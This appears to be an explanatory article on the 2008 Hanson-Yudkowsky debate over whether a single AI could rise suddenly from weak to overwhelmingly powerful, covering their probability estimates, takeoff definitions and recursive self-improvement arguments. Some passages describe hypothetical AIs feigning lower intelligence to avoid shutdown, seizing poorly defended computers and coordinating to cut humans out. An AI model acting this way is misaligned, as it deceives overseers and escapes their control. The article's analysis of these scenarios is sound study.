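# The chance that a single AI goes suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful: the 2008 estimates and the dispute over them

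## The 2008 debate and its two numbers

In the second half of 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how machine intelligence would arrive. Both expected it to change the world more than almost anything before it. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would probably improve itself so fast that nobody else could keep up. Hanson thought this very unlikely. On 18 November he put the chance below 1% and wrote that, as far as he could tell, Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

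Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He had trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky, then twenty-nine, was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worked on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of giving a very powerful machine goals that people could live with. The two men shared the blog, so they debated in alternating posts, and readers argued in the comments. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts on copying human brains into software, and James Miller contributed one. The posts fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a free e-book.

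### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea at the centre of the debate was more than forty years old. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same in turn. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

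Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which he claimed that humanity's survival depends on building the machine early.

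Someone could accept every step of Good's three-sentence argument and still side with either Hanson or Yudkowsky in 2008. The argument includes no timescale, so it holds whether a machine needs forty years or an afternoon to design its successor. It also holds whether one laboratory owns all the machines or ten thousand firms own a few each. And Good started from a machine already better than any human at everything, whereas the AI that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about starts out weak.

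An intelligence explosion, in the general sense, is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that happens inside one system or project and takes hours to weeks, or at most a very few years. Both men also called this "foom", for the sound of something going up all at once. An intelligence explosion spread over a whole economy, with many competing owners and no runaway leader, would not be a hard takeoff, however fast the economy grew.

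Good had guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Hanson and Yudkowsky instead distinguished between hand-coded AI and brain emulation. Hand-coded AI meant machine intelligence that people program directly, relying, in Hanson's words, on "a few big and lots of little insights". The label puzzled at least one reader at the time, who asked whether it meant writing separate modules for vision, planning and so on, one after another. In the debate it mostly marked a contrast with brain emulation, in which researchers scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. They would need to copy the brain's parts and how they behave, but not to work out why the brain produces thought. Once one emulation runs, its owner can make more of them. According to Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Hanson expected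 this to lead to cheap copies of human minds, and soon to vast changes in the labour market and the whole economy.

### "Setting the Stage"

The two argued briefly about the subject in June 2008 and returned to it in November. Hanson opened with a parable in which a venture capitalist receives a business plan from UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for making tools. UberTool plans to keep its best improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what it would take to convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. A few days later he asked why anyone should find a small team of AI minds, or a single one, more believable in the same role.

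Yudkowsky answered on 18 November with a post on method. He argued that reasoning loosely from causes works better than extending past trends when an event has no real precedent. Hanson replied in a comment that it was time to see the analysis suggesting that hand-coded AI would come within decades, as a single machine able to take over the world.

The same day, Hanson posted *Setting The Stage*, a summary of where he thought the two of them stood. In it he described their differing views on "singularity". The e-book version uses "intelligence explosion" instead, but gives the same probabilities.

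He began with seven points of agreement. Machine intelligence would have nearly unprecedented effects and dangers, and it already deserved serious thought. People might reach it by direct coding or by emulating brains. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest that it would come in the next few decades. Some people should already be thinking about how to make such machines "friendly". Many people said silly things on the subject, and it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite. Mathematics and deep insights, above all from probability, could be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies. Long-term historical trends were informative about the future, but not strongly.

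Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a lot that few other people accepted in 2008. Five years later Haggstrom, a mathematician who admired both men, still found them almost entirely ignored in mainstream discussion. Hanson was also generous to write down the last two points, since his own forecasts relied on long-term trends far more than Yudkowsky's did.

Hanson considered the first difference between them modest. He thought brain emulation would probably succeed before hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. Hanson argued that reasonable projections put emulation about two to six decades away, while most older AI researchers believed that success by direct coding was many decades off, and he accepted their judgment.

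Hanson wrote that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky seemed to be over the chance that a single hand-coded AI "will suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put the chance at "less than 1%" and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

Both figures are bounds. "Less than 1%" could mean one chance in 110 or one in a million, and "over 10%" could mean 11% or 90%, so we know only that the two estimates differ by at least a factor of ten. The first figure is Hanson's own estimate. The second is his reading of Yudkowsky, made before Yudkowsky had set out his case at any length in the November exchange. Hanson thought his own low figure followed from ideas that economists had long used to study growth, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had worked out for himself. In his view, the burden was therefore on Yudkowsky to show why anyone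 should expect hand-coded AI to come soon, and in the form of one suddenly superpowerful machine.

### What Yudkowsky said himself

In his first response, Yudkowsky corrected the history but did not address the number. He wrote that Hanson gave him too much credit, since I. J. Good had suggested the intelligence explosion, numerous other AI researchers believed something similar, and he himself was "hardly its inventor". Hanson answered that he had not meant to call Yudkowsky the originator. He complained that earlier descriptions of hard takeoff were "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of the economics of growth, and said he wanted the best version so that he could criticise it.

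One reader did not see why a factor of ten mattered, since a 1% chance of an event this dangerous was unacceptable and so was a 0.1% chance. Another asked whether the debate was about a probability of 0.1 versus 0.01 for a hard takeoff in the next hundred years. He said that would be an anticlimax, unless Yudkowsky's true figure was much higher, such as 70%. Yudkowsky replied, "Next century? Sure, >70%." Hanson restated this as the chance of a "friendliness-needing event by 2108", gave his own estimate as "<1%", and agreed that the disagreement was substantial.

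Yudkowsky's estimate was 70%, seven times the 10% floor that Hanson had guessed for him. The gap between his estimate and Hanson's appears to be at least seventyfold, but the two figures may not be for exactly the same event. The exchange about the next century left out the words "without warning", and Hanson told a different reader that he had meant a conditional probability. Another reader, commenting under *Setting The Stage*, asked whether the 70% already allowed for some other catastrophe halting technological progress first. In the e-book, only Yudkowsky's remark about Good and Hanson's answer to it follow the post, so readers of that chapter see "over 10%" but not the later exchange.

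On 1 December Yudkowsky restated his view without a percentage. He wrote that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By the end of the increase, the AI would be far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technological advances that would take humans decades. "Likely" ordinarily means more than an even chance, so it fits the 70% well but would be an odd word for 11% or 12%. The tenfold gap in Hanson's post is therefore best read as a minimum, and the actual gap was probably much larger.

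In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that most people who rejected the scenario rejected the word "fast", but Hanson rejected "local". That was fair, because Hanson had argued from earlier jumps in growth, such as the rise of farming and of industry, that another jump might be near, and that the economy's doubling time could then fall to between a week and a month. He expected an upheaval on that scale to spread through a whole economy, and doubted that it would be confined to one machine.

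### After 2008

Neither man persuaded the other. On 10 December Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but that "there's just not much there". The next day Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them, so that they could at least be clear on what they disputed. The series ended soon afterwards.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. According to Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The motion was milder than the 2008 claim because it didn't require the machine to start out weak or the change to come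 without warning. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson made little of his "win", since in his experience contrarians usually win such debates.

MIRI published the e-book in 2013, adding a transcript of the Jane Street debate, a summary of the dispute by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case more rigorously. According to Dai and Crowley, Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 in an overview with the same title as the e-book.

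When Haggstrom reviewed the e-book, he found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of it, but on who was right his answer was "I don't know". He also pointed out that the disagreement was awkward for these two men in particular, because both tried to reason as Bayesians, who hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and both knew Robert Aumann's theorem about such reasoners. Under the theorem, two Bayesians must have equal estimates of an event if they start from the same initial probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. This is because an honest estimate is itself evidence. If a well-informed person says 70% and I say 1%, that person may have seen something I missed, and I should revise my estimate. By this standard, a lasting gap means that at least one party is reasoning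 badly, and Yudkowsky in particular kept returning to this problem. Haggstrom disagreed with that conclusion because the theorem requires a shared starting point, nobody has been able to say what the correct one is, and two careful people who start from different places can go on disagreeing without either being irrational.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably come within a century, that it would matter enormously, and that someone should prepare for it. They had also read the same arguments and answered each other for weeks. This makes it harder to explain why Hanson put the chance of a single AI going suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it ten or even seventy times as high.

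## What the claim says, word by word

Part of the gap between the two numbers comes from the wording. Hanson's sentence contains six conditions: a single, hand-coded AI must go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. If any condition is not met, the 2008 claim is false, however much machines change the world in some other way.

A claim that requires several conditions to hold can't be more probable than the least probable of them. For any two conditions A and B, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The last factor is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at most P(A), and by the same reasoning at most P(B). Adding more conditions can't raise the probability. So someone who gives "single" a 1% chance can put the whole claim at 1% or less without any view on the other five conditions.

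If each condition has the same probability, given that the ones before it hold, six conditions at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 68% each multiply to about 10%, which was Hanson's guess at the lowest estimate Yudkowsky would give. So someone who thinks each step is slightly less likely than not will end up near Hanson's own estimate, while a figure over 10% requires steps that are, on average, about twice as likely as not. Each probability has to assume the earlier conditions hold because one condition can make another more likely. An AI that rises within a week leaves its rivals little time to copy it, so "suddenly" makes "single" more likely. Multiplying six separate guesses as if they were unrelated would therefore give too low an answer.

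### What the conditions exclude

"Single" excludes explosive growth that many owners share, so Hanson's estimate of below 1% does not cover it. Yudkowsky feared that outcome too, and wrote late in the debate that many AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems.

"Nearly powerless" excludes Good's ultraintelligent machine, and also an AI that already does much of the world's work before its final rise. In a post of 10 December, Hanson measured power as total capacity to do things, something like economic product. The world has roughly ten billion people, so he reckoned that anything able to take it over must be about ten powers of ten bigger than one person. The AI would presumably start far below one person. He guessed that the whole climb came to over twenty powers of ten, "or sixty doublings". (Sixty doublings actually make about eighteen powers of ten,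 so the figures are loose.)

Yudkowsky replied that twenty powers of ten in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected people to spend some years pushing the AI up to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six powers of ten before it had advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), and by more afterwards. Hanson was therefore timing the AI's whole development, while Yudkowsky was timing only the part after the critical point. By Yudkowsky's measure, an AI could spend years as a visible but unimpressive research project and still count as rising suddenly.

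"Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky's post of 1 December, is the best guide to what "overwhelmingly powerful" means. The AI has to be able to act on the world on a scale that nobody can match, and being far smarter than anything else around is not enough. Yudkowsky expected it to get nanotechnology by a route such as ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in seventy-two hours. He expressly ruled out a harmless "little Einstein" with no robot hands.

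"Suddenly" and "without warning" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. A hurricane can flatten a town in an hour after forecasters have warned of it for days. An AI's slow rise to power can also come without warning if the AI or the people running the project hide it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. Its IQ is now 200, and it would need 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they know how close it is, its best plan is to seem less intelligent than it is for a year. Outsiders would then see a sudden change, even though its intelligence had grown steadily.

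Yudkowsky's definition of 1 December doesn't include "without warning" or set a starting level. It is therefore broader than Hanson's sentence, and a person could consistently give it a higher probability.

### From weeks to two years

Ten days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky widened it further, writing that his core argument did not require the rise to take only a week and would still hold if it took two years. He reasoned that machines operate on a different timescale from people. A processor core running at two billion steps a second gets through about 10^15 successive steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky considered that whole range a narrow window, and thought that if the rise happened at all, its top speed would probably seem fast to a human.

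Two years is about a hundred times as long as one week. Any rise that fits into a week also fits into two years, so the two-year claim is at least as probable as the one-week claim, and perhaps much more probable. To fit Hanson's sixty doublings into a week, the AI's capacity would have to double about every three hours, compared with about every twelve days over two years. Twelve days is within the range of a week to a month that Hanson forecast for the economy's doubling time, though one machine starting from almost nothing is different from a whole economy. He therefore had much less reason to object to the speed in the two-year version, which leaves the dispute over whether one project could achieve the rise alone.

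The longer rise makes "without warning" harder to satisfy. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. The two-year version therefore requires secrecy, which Yudkowsky thought difficult but possible.

### Hanson's emulation economy

The future Hanson thought more likely, which he described in the post "Emulations Go Foom", also involved very fast change. It begins when an attempt to emulate a human brain that has a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Dozens of groups then try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leading group could be much more than a year ahead.

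The leading project then works on making its emulations cheaper. Hanson expected it to cut costs by several powers of ten quickly, after which further savings would become hard to find. Some project starts selling once an emulation costs substantially less than the wages of a profession whose members it can scan. It may take months or years for regulators to give approval and for customers to reorganise their work. Meanwhile information leaks and competitors catch up, and the first group to make an emulation may not be the first to sell one. The winners might make trillions of dollars, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson did not see how anyone could take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

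An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson expected the transition to such growth to take a few years at most. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting gradual change, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. That description reflects how widely he thought the gains would spread, but it badly understates the speed he forecast in 2008. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he estimated that the next transition would take roughly a decade.

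Carl Shulman objected that the first group to succeed with emulations could copy a few loyal experts millions of times. The copies would start with the same aims, and their owner could test them and restore them from saved versions if they drifted. They would form a cartel larger and more united than any before it. Hanson doubted that they would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. If Shulman was right, emulations could produce a sudden, local and overwhelming rise to power. The only reason this would not fit the 2008 claim is that nobody coded the minds by hand.

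### Other definitions of a fast takeoff

Later writers have drawn the line between fast and slow takeoffs in different places, so their probabilities are for different events. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond any human. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" spans fast and moderate, and his two-year rise is moderate. Bostrom thought a faster takeoff made a single winner more likely, but his categories don't require one.

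The alignment researcher Paul Christiano measured speed by the world economy instead. In "Takeoff Speeds", a post of February 2018, he defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and he predicted that this would happen. Even a slow takeoff would involve growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary, since world output now takes about twenty-five years to double.

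This test does not depend on who owns the machines. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched the history of world output for doublings that came without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found a probable case at the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, though the records are sparse. By the same four-to-one pattern, farming may have been a fast takeoff, yet no single band of farmers took over the world. Hanson's emulation economy might also be fast by Christiano's test, because if the transition takes only a few years, there may be no time for a full four-year doubling before output starts doubling monthly.

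A takeoff can also count as fast under this test when the technology developed slowly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI can improve for years while its part remains too small to affect total output. By the time that part dominates the total, it may already be growing fast enough to double world output in a year. The output figures would have given people almost no warning, even though they had plenty from the technology itself.

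The reverse combination is possible too. Many ordinary AIs could double world output over four years, and one new AI could still go suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful afterwards. That AI would face far stronger rivals, as Hanson said of an AI that appeared in a world of emulations.

Forecasters also argue about discontinuities, meaning jumps off an existing trend. A sudden rise to power doesn't need one. The essay on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, though the underlying trend is smooth throughout. A jump also need not bring power. The same essay describes AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a real discontinuity over earlier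 Go programs, but AlphaGo gained no power outside the game.

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AIs improve AI programs fast enough to cause explosive growth without any additional computer chips. Yudkowsky expected something like this at first, with the AI improving itself to near the limits of its current hardware. But he also described an AI that speeds up by renting more computers or seizing poorly defended ones, so his hard takeoff can include new hardware. A software-only explosion also need not be local, since several laboratories could go through one at the same time.

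### Five test cases

| Case | What fits | What fails or is in doubt | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emulation economy that doubles every month | Very fast growth | Many owners; not hand-coded | No |
| One laboratory a year ahead of all others | One project leads | A lead is not yet a sudden rise or overwhelming power | Not by itself |
| Thousands of copies of one model | Shared design and perhaps shared aims | Copies may serve different owners or goals | Only if they act as one and the other conditions hold |
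| One AI's secret two-year rise to dominance | Single, unannounced, overwhelming | Too slow for "weeks or hours" | Only with the two-year allowance |
| An AI that is brilliant and contained | One AI, perhaps a sudden gain in ability | It cannot act on the world | No |

How much power a one-year lead gives depends on how fast everything is growing. If everything doubles every twenty-five years, a one-year lead puts the leader about 3% ahead. If everything doubles every month, the same lead puts it ahead by a factor of about four thousand. The monthly figure assumes that followers cannot copy the leader or buy from it, but Hanson thought they could do both.

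The copies are harder to classify. They could all belong to one project and pursue one goal, or each could work for a different customer against the others. Whether they count as "single" depends on whether they act together, not on the number of minds or machines. Shulman and Hanson disagreed about whether emulations would act together.

### Hand-coded and trained AI

In the strictest sense, a hand-coded AI is one whose knowledge people enter piece by piece. The long-running Cyc project comes close. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* explains that Cyc's builders were making a vast database of logically connected facts. To record that Bob works as an engineer, they would link an entry for Bob to an entry for "engineer" through a relation meaning "works as".

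Yudkowsky's AI, the one at the centre of the 2008 debate, would have learned most of what it knew. He thought that intelligence meant being able to learn lots of things, and that architecture, the general design of a mind, mattered more than stored knowledge. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. A small group of programmer-teachers would give his AI its first lessons, and it would later learn from what he called "a huge pool of e-data". People would write the code that did the learning, and Yudkowsky expected the AI eventually to understand that code fully and rewrite it.

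Today's leading systems only partly resemble this. Engineers write the code that lays out a neural network and trains it. The training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its output fits the data or earns a high score. Those numbers, which nobody wrote, largely determine how the system answers a question. Reading the training code doesn't explain how the finished system produces its answers in the way that reading a conventional program explains what it does.

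If "hand-coded" is read literally, the 2008 claim is about an approach that AI developers have mostly not taken. It could still come true, since trained systems might help people write a hand-coded AI. Shulman suggested in 2008 that emulated researchers could do the same. But an estimate of the literal claim has little bearing on the systems that companies are building now.

The broad reading covers any single AI that is not a brain emulation. It fits the purpose of the original distinction, because Hanson named only direct coding and emulation as feasible routes and gave trained networks no separate category. Later writers mostly use the broad reading. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate in terms of adding computing power and using AIs' own abilities, and does not mention hand-coding. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post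 in which Hanson allows that AI might come to dominate the economy as emulations or in "more alien forms".

Every case of the literal claim is also a case of the broad one, so the broad claim is at least as probable. If the 2008 figure of over 10% holds for the literal claim, it also holds for the broad one, but the figure of less than 1% for the literal claim sets no upper limit on the broad one. Hanson probably meant his figure of less than 1% to cover everything except emulation, and if so it applies to both claims. He did not say so in 2008, so anyone who applies it to trained networks is relying on a guess about what he meant.

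## Why self-improvement might make progress sudden

The 2008 claim requires an AI's power to rise suddenly, whether people write its code or train it. Yudkowsky expected this mainly because a capable enough AI could work on its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. He called this recursive self-improvement. His original argument is mostly in two posts from early December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", which are included in the e-book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) restated it at much greater length, and he wrote when announcing that report that he hoped it would be a more coherent successor to the debate.

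### A mind that can change its own foundations

Yudkowsky sorted the causes of an achievement, such as a bridge, into five levels, where a change at a low level affects everything above it. The lowest level, which he called metacognitive, is whatever designs the mind: natural selection for people, and programmers for an AI. The second, the cognitive level, is the machinery of thought, such as the way a brain stores memories, which its owner cannot inspect. The third is metaknowledge, or knowledge about how to find things out, with science as the main example. The fourth is ordinary knowledge, such as how gravity works, and the fifth is the object level, the job of building the bridge.

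Throughout recorded history, the two lowest levels have hardly changed. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, then changed them little while people invented farming, writing and science. People got much better at using their brains but couldn't redesign them.

An AI might be able to turn object-level work into a change at the metacognitive level, improving how it thinks. Suppose programmers give it the ordinary job of inventing a better way to store and retrieve memories than method X, which the AI happens to use itself. If it succeeds, it can install the new method and will think better on its next job.

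Hanson wasn't convinced that this was new in the way that mattered. Many past innovations had let people deliberately change things they previously had to take as given, and each had helped everything else grow. He asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as "recursive". Yudkowsky replied that inventing agriculture, and using the surplus to support more inventors, is a different process from rewriting one's own source code, and that people should admit this before arguing over whether the two would behave alike. I think he was right about that, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be.

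Yudkowsky also expected jumps for reasons other than recursion. One development can lead to another in a cascade, as farming led to cities and then to people who could specialise for life. A single insight, such as calculus, can make a whole class of problems easy to solve. Progress can be uneven because good ideas are crowded together in some places and sparse in others.

Yudkowsky put particular weight on resource overhangs, which are existing resources that an AI could acquire all at once. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes to itself that it has already thought of. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a legal way to rent more. He allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its self-improvement only tenfold. Even so, the fifty years would become five, or less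 if the early changes made the later ones easier.

### From simple to compound interest

Yudkowsky used a bond that pays $10 a year to show how recursion affects growth. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total, y, depends only on the number of years, t, so y = f(t). Here y = m × t, where m is the yearly payment.

An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets a larger payment each year. The rate of growth now depends on how much the owner has already accumulated, so the equation becomes dy/dt = f(y). In the simplest case, dy/dt = m × y, where m is now the interest rate. If y starts at 1, the solution is y = e^(mt), which is exponential growth.

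Yudkowsky thought the arrival of self-improving AI would be a change of this kind. In his account, natural selection had worked on brains with roughly constant power, and brains had improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains, which stayed roughly constant, had then produced knowledge at a rate he described as exponential or faster. An AI that redesigned itself would use the knowledge it produced to improve the intelligence producing it. He therefore saw no reason to expect these trends to continue, since "the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not".

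He did not believe that anyone could get a realistic description of an AI by solving such equations, because real progress would include bottlenecks and lucky finds. In a postscript he also took back part of what he had said about knowledge. He thought the output of goods had clearly grown exponentially, but he wasn't sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of history before.

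### Fermi's pile

His best-known illustration comes from physics. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked uranium and graphite into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

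Fermi had worked out that the pile would pass k = 1 between its fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. His team added the last layer with neutron-absorbing rods in place, then pulled one rod out in stages. After each earlier pull, the radiation rose and levelled off. After the final pull, of twelve inches, k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky compared this with a k of 0.9994. The two numbers differ by about a tenth of one percent, but the difference compounds. Over 10,000 rounds, multiplying by 0.9994 each time shrinks a quantity to about 0.0025 of its original size, while multiplying by 1.0006 makes it about 400 times as large. Fifty-seven layers would therefore behave very differently from fifty-six.

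The speed of such a reaction also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky explained in 2013 that about 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile emerged late, and that the reaction could not have sustained itself without them. This delay kept the doubling time at two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, rewriting a program resembles the fast reaction, and waiting years for a new chip factory resembles the slow one.

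Yudkowsky pointed out that every round in the pile repeats the same event, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to find a new one each time, and the next may be harder or easier than the last, so the AI's k can change over time.

### Does recursion have to flatline or blow up?

Yudkowsky concluded that when a process like this feeds back into itself, it "should either flatline or blow up". He thought progress would be steady and at a pace people could follow only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he called a narrow keyhole.

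He would be right if k were fixed, since any value other than exactly 1 leads to decay or exponential growth. But his own equation, dy/dt = f(y), also allows other outcomes. In the simple family dy/dt = y^a, starting from y = 1, the exponent a measures how strongly an AI's present ability speeds up its further improvement.

| a | y at t = 5 | Time for the first doubling | Time for sixty doublings |
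|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 | 0.74 | about 20,500 |
| 1 | 148 | 0.69 | 42 |
| 1.2 | has just become infinite | 0.65 | just under 5 |

When a is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When a is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so in practice the equation would stop holding when the AI reached some limit.

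So growth with a below 1 neither flatlines nor blows up, and this covers a wide range of cases. The three curves are hard to tell apart at first because their first doublings take almost the same time. Hanson roughly measured the whole climb, from nearly powerless to able to take over the world, as sixty doublings. If one unit of time is a day, that climb takes 56 years at a = 0.8, six weeks at a = 1 and five days at a = 1.2. The claim that growth must either flatline or blow up therefore needs evidence about a and about how long the unit of time is. If the unit were a decade, an AI with a = 1.2 would still take almost fifty years.

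By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing three cases: an "intelligence fizzle", an "intelligence combustion" and an explosion. In a fizzle, an AI that does w units of work on itself gains only log(w), so reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. If w is 1,000, the first result is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and later ones barely change. In a combustion, AI progress feeds on itself but grows at a manageable pace, like the world economy, a view he roughly attributed to Hanson. He still expected any single self-improving mind to either get stuck or break through, with only a narrow border between the two, but he now treated the size of the returns as an open problem that economists could help solve.

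### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence about the returns came from human ancestry. If better brains had become steadily harder to design, each step towards humans should have taken much longer than the last. He saw no sign of this, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human intelligence did not need a hundred times the brain tissue of a chimpanzee. Our brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

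A simple model shows what this would imply for a. Suppose a mind's intelligence is y = C^p, where C is the total design effort that has gone into it. Evolution supplies effort at a constant rate, so intelligence rises in a straight line over time if p = 1 and curves upward if p is higher. If the mind instead supplies the effort itself, at a rate equal to its own intelligence, then dC/dt = y and dy/dt = p × y^(2 − 1/p), so a = 2 − 1/p. A straight line under evolution therefore gives a = 1, an upward curve with p = 1.25 gives a = 1.2, and a p of about 0.83 gives a = 0.8.

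Yudkowsky read the fossil record as "linear or accelerating", which puts *a* at 1 or somewhat above. This favors his case over the fizzle, but not decisively. A value of exactly 1 means steady exponential growth, which he considered too much of a coincidence. Small errors in reading the fossils would also be enough to move *a* above or below 1. And the model assumes that a mind twice as intelligent improves itself twice as fast, which can't be determined from fossils.

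Yudkowsky defended the reading in more detail in the 2013 report. He considered the objection that he had picked a few named fossils that suited him, and answered that brain size over time, along with tools and campfires, also looked like a straight line or a slight upward curve. He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the human body's supply. When a mutation made brains more efficient, evolution could have produced a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so both extra brain tissue and extra intelligence must have been worth the energy they required.

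A harder objection was that competition among our ancestors may have come to depend more and more on intelligence, so that far more selection went into the later steps. Returns could then have been falling while the fossil record still showed steady progress. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably intensified, and that this could explain the apparent acceleration, but he thought there was a limit to how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the population's size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations, so if each improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny benefit, evolution would mostly have stopped.

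However, this limit applies to fitness, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness if, for example, everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. Yudkowsky mentioned this possibility himself and thought it left a little room for diminishing returns.

Hanson explained humans' lead over chimpanzees differently. In a July 2011 summary of his position, he credited culture, the ability to pass on what one has learned and add to it. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough language and enough use for it, and then it brings a great deal. A modest change in the brain could therefore have had enormous results without a great leap in the design of minds. Christiano argued in "Takeoff Speeds" that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. AI developers deliberately select for usefulness at every stage, so he expected their systems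 to become useful much more steadily.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about evolution, engineers might face a different curve. He argued that engineers should more easily find anything that blind selection could find. Evolution almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is no use to an animal, but an engineer can picture the whole wheel before building it. His argument is persuasive about the overall difficulty of the task, but whether progress is sudden depends on how the difficulty changes along the way. The task could be easier for engineers at every point and still get harder faster than it did for evolution. Yudkowsky conceded that this was possible but said it would astonish him.

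### Programs that ran out of steam

By 2008 people had built software that improved itself, but none of it had set off runaway improvement. An optimizing compiler, for example, translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Programmers can run one on itself. Since it is meant to make a program faster without changing what it does, the result is usually a faster version of the same compiler, and a second pass gains nothing.

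Yudkowsky worked through a more favourable case, in which the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried everything. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can search a little further on the second pass and reach 24%. The third pass brings the total to 24.8%, and later passes never take it beyond 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

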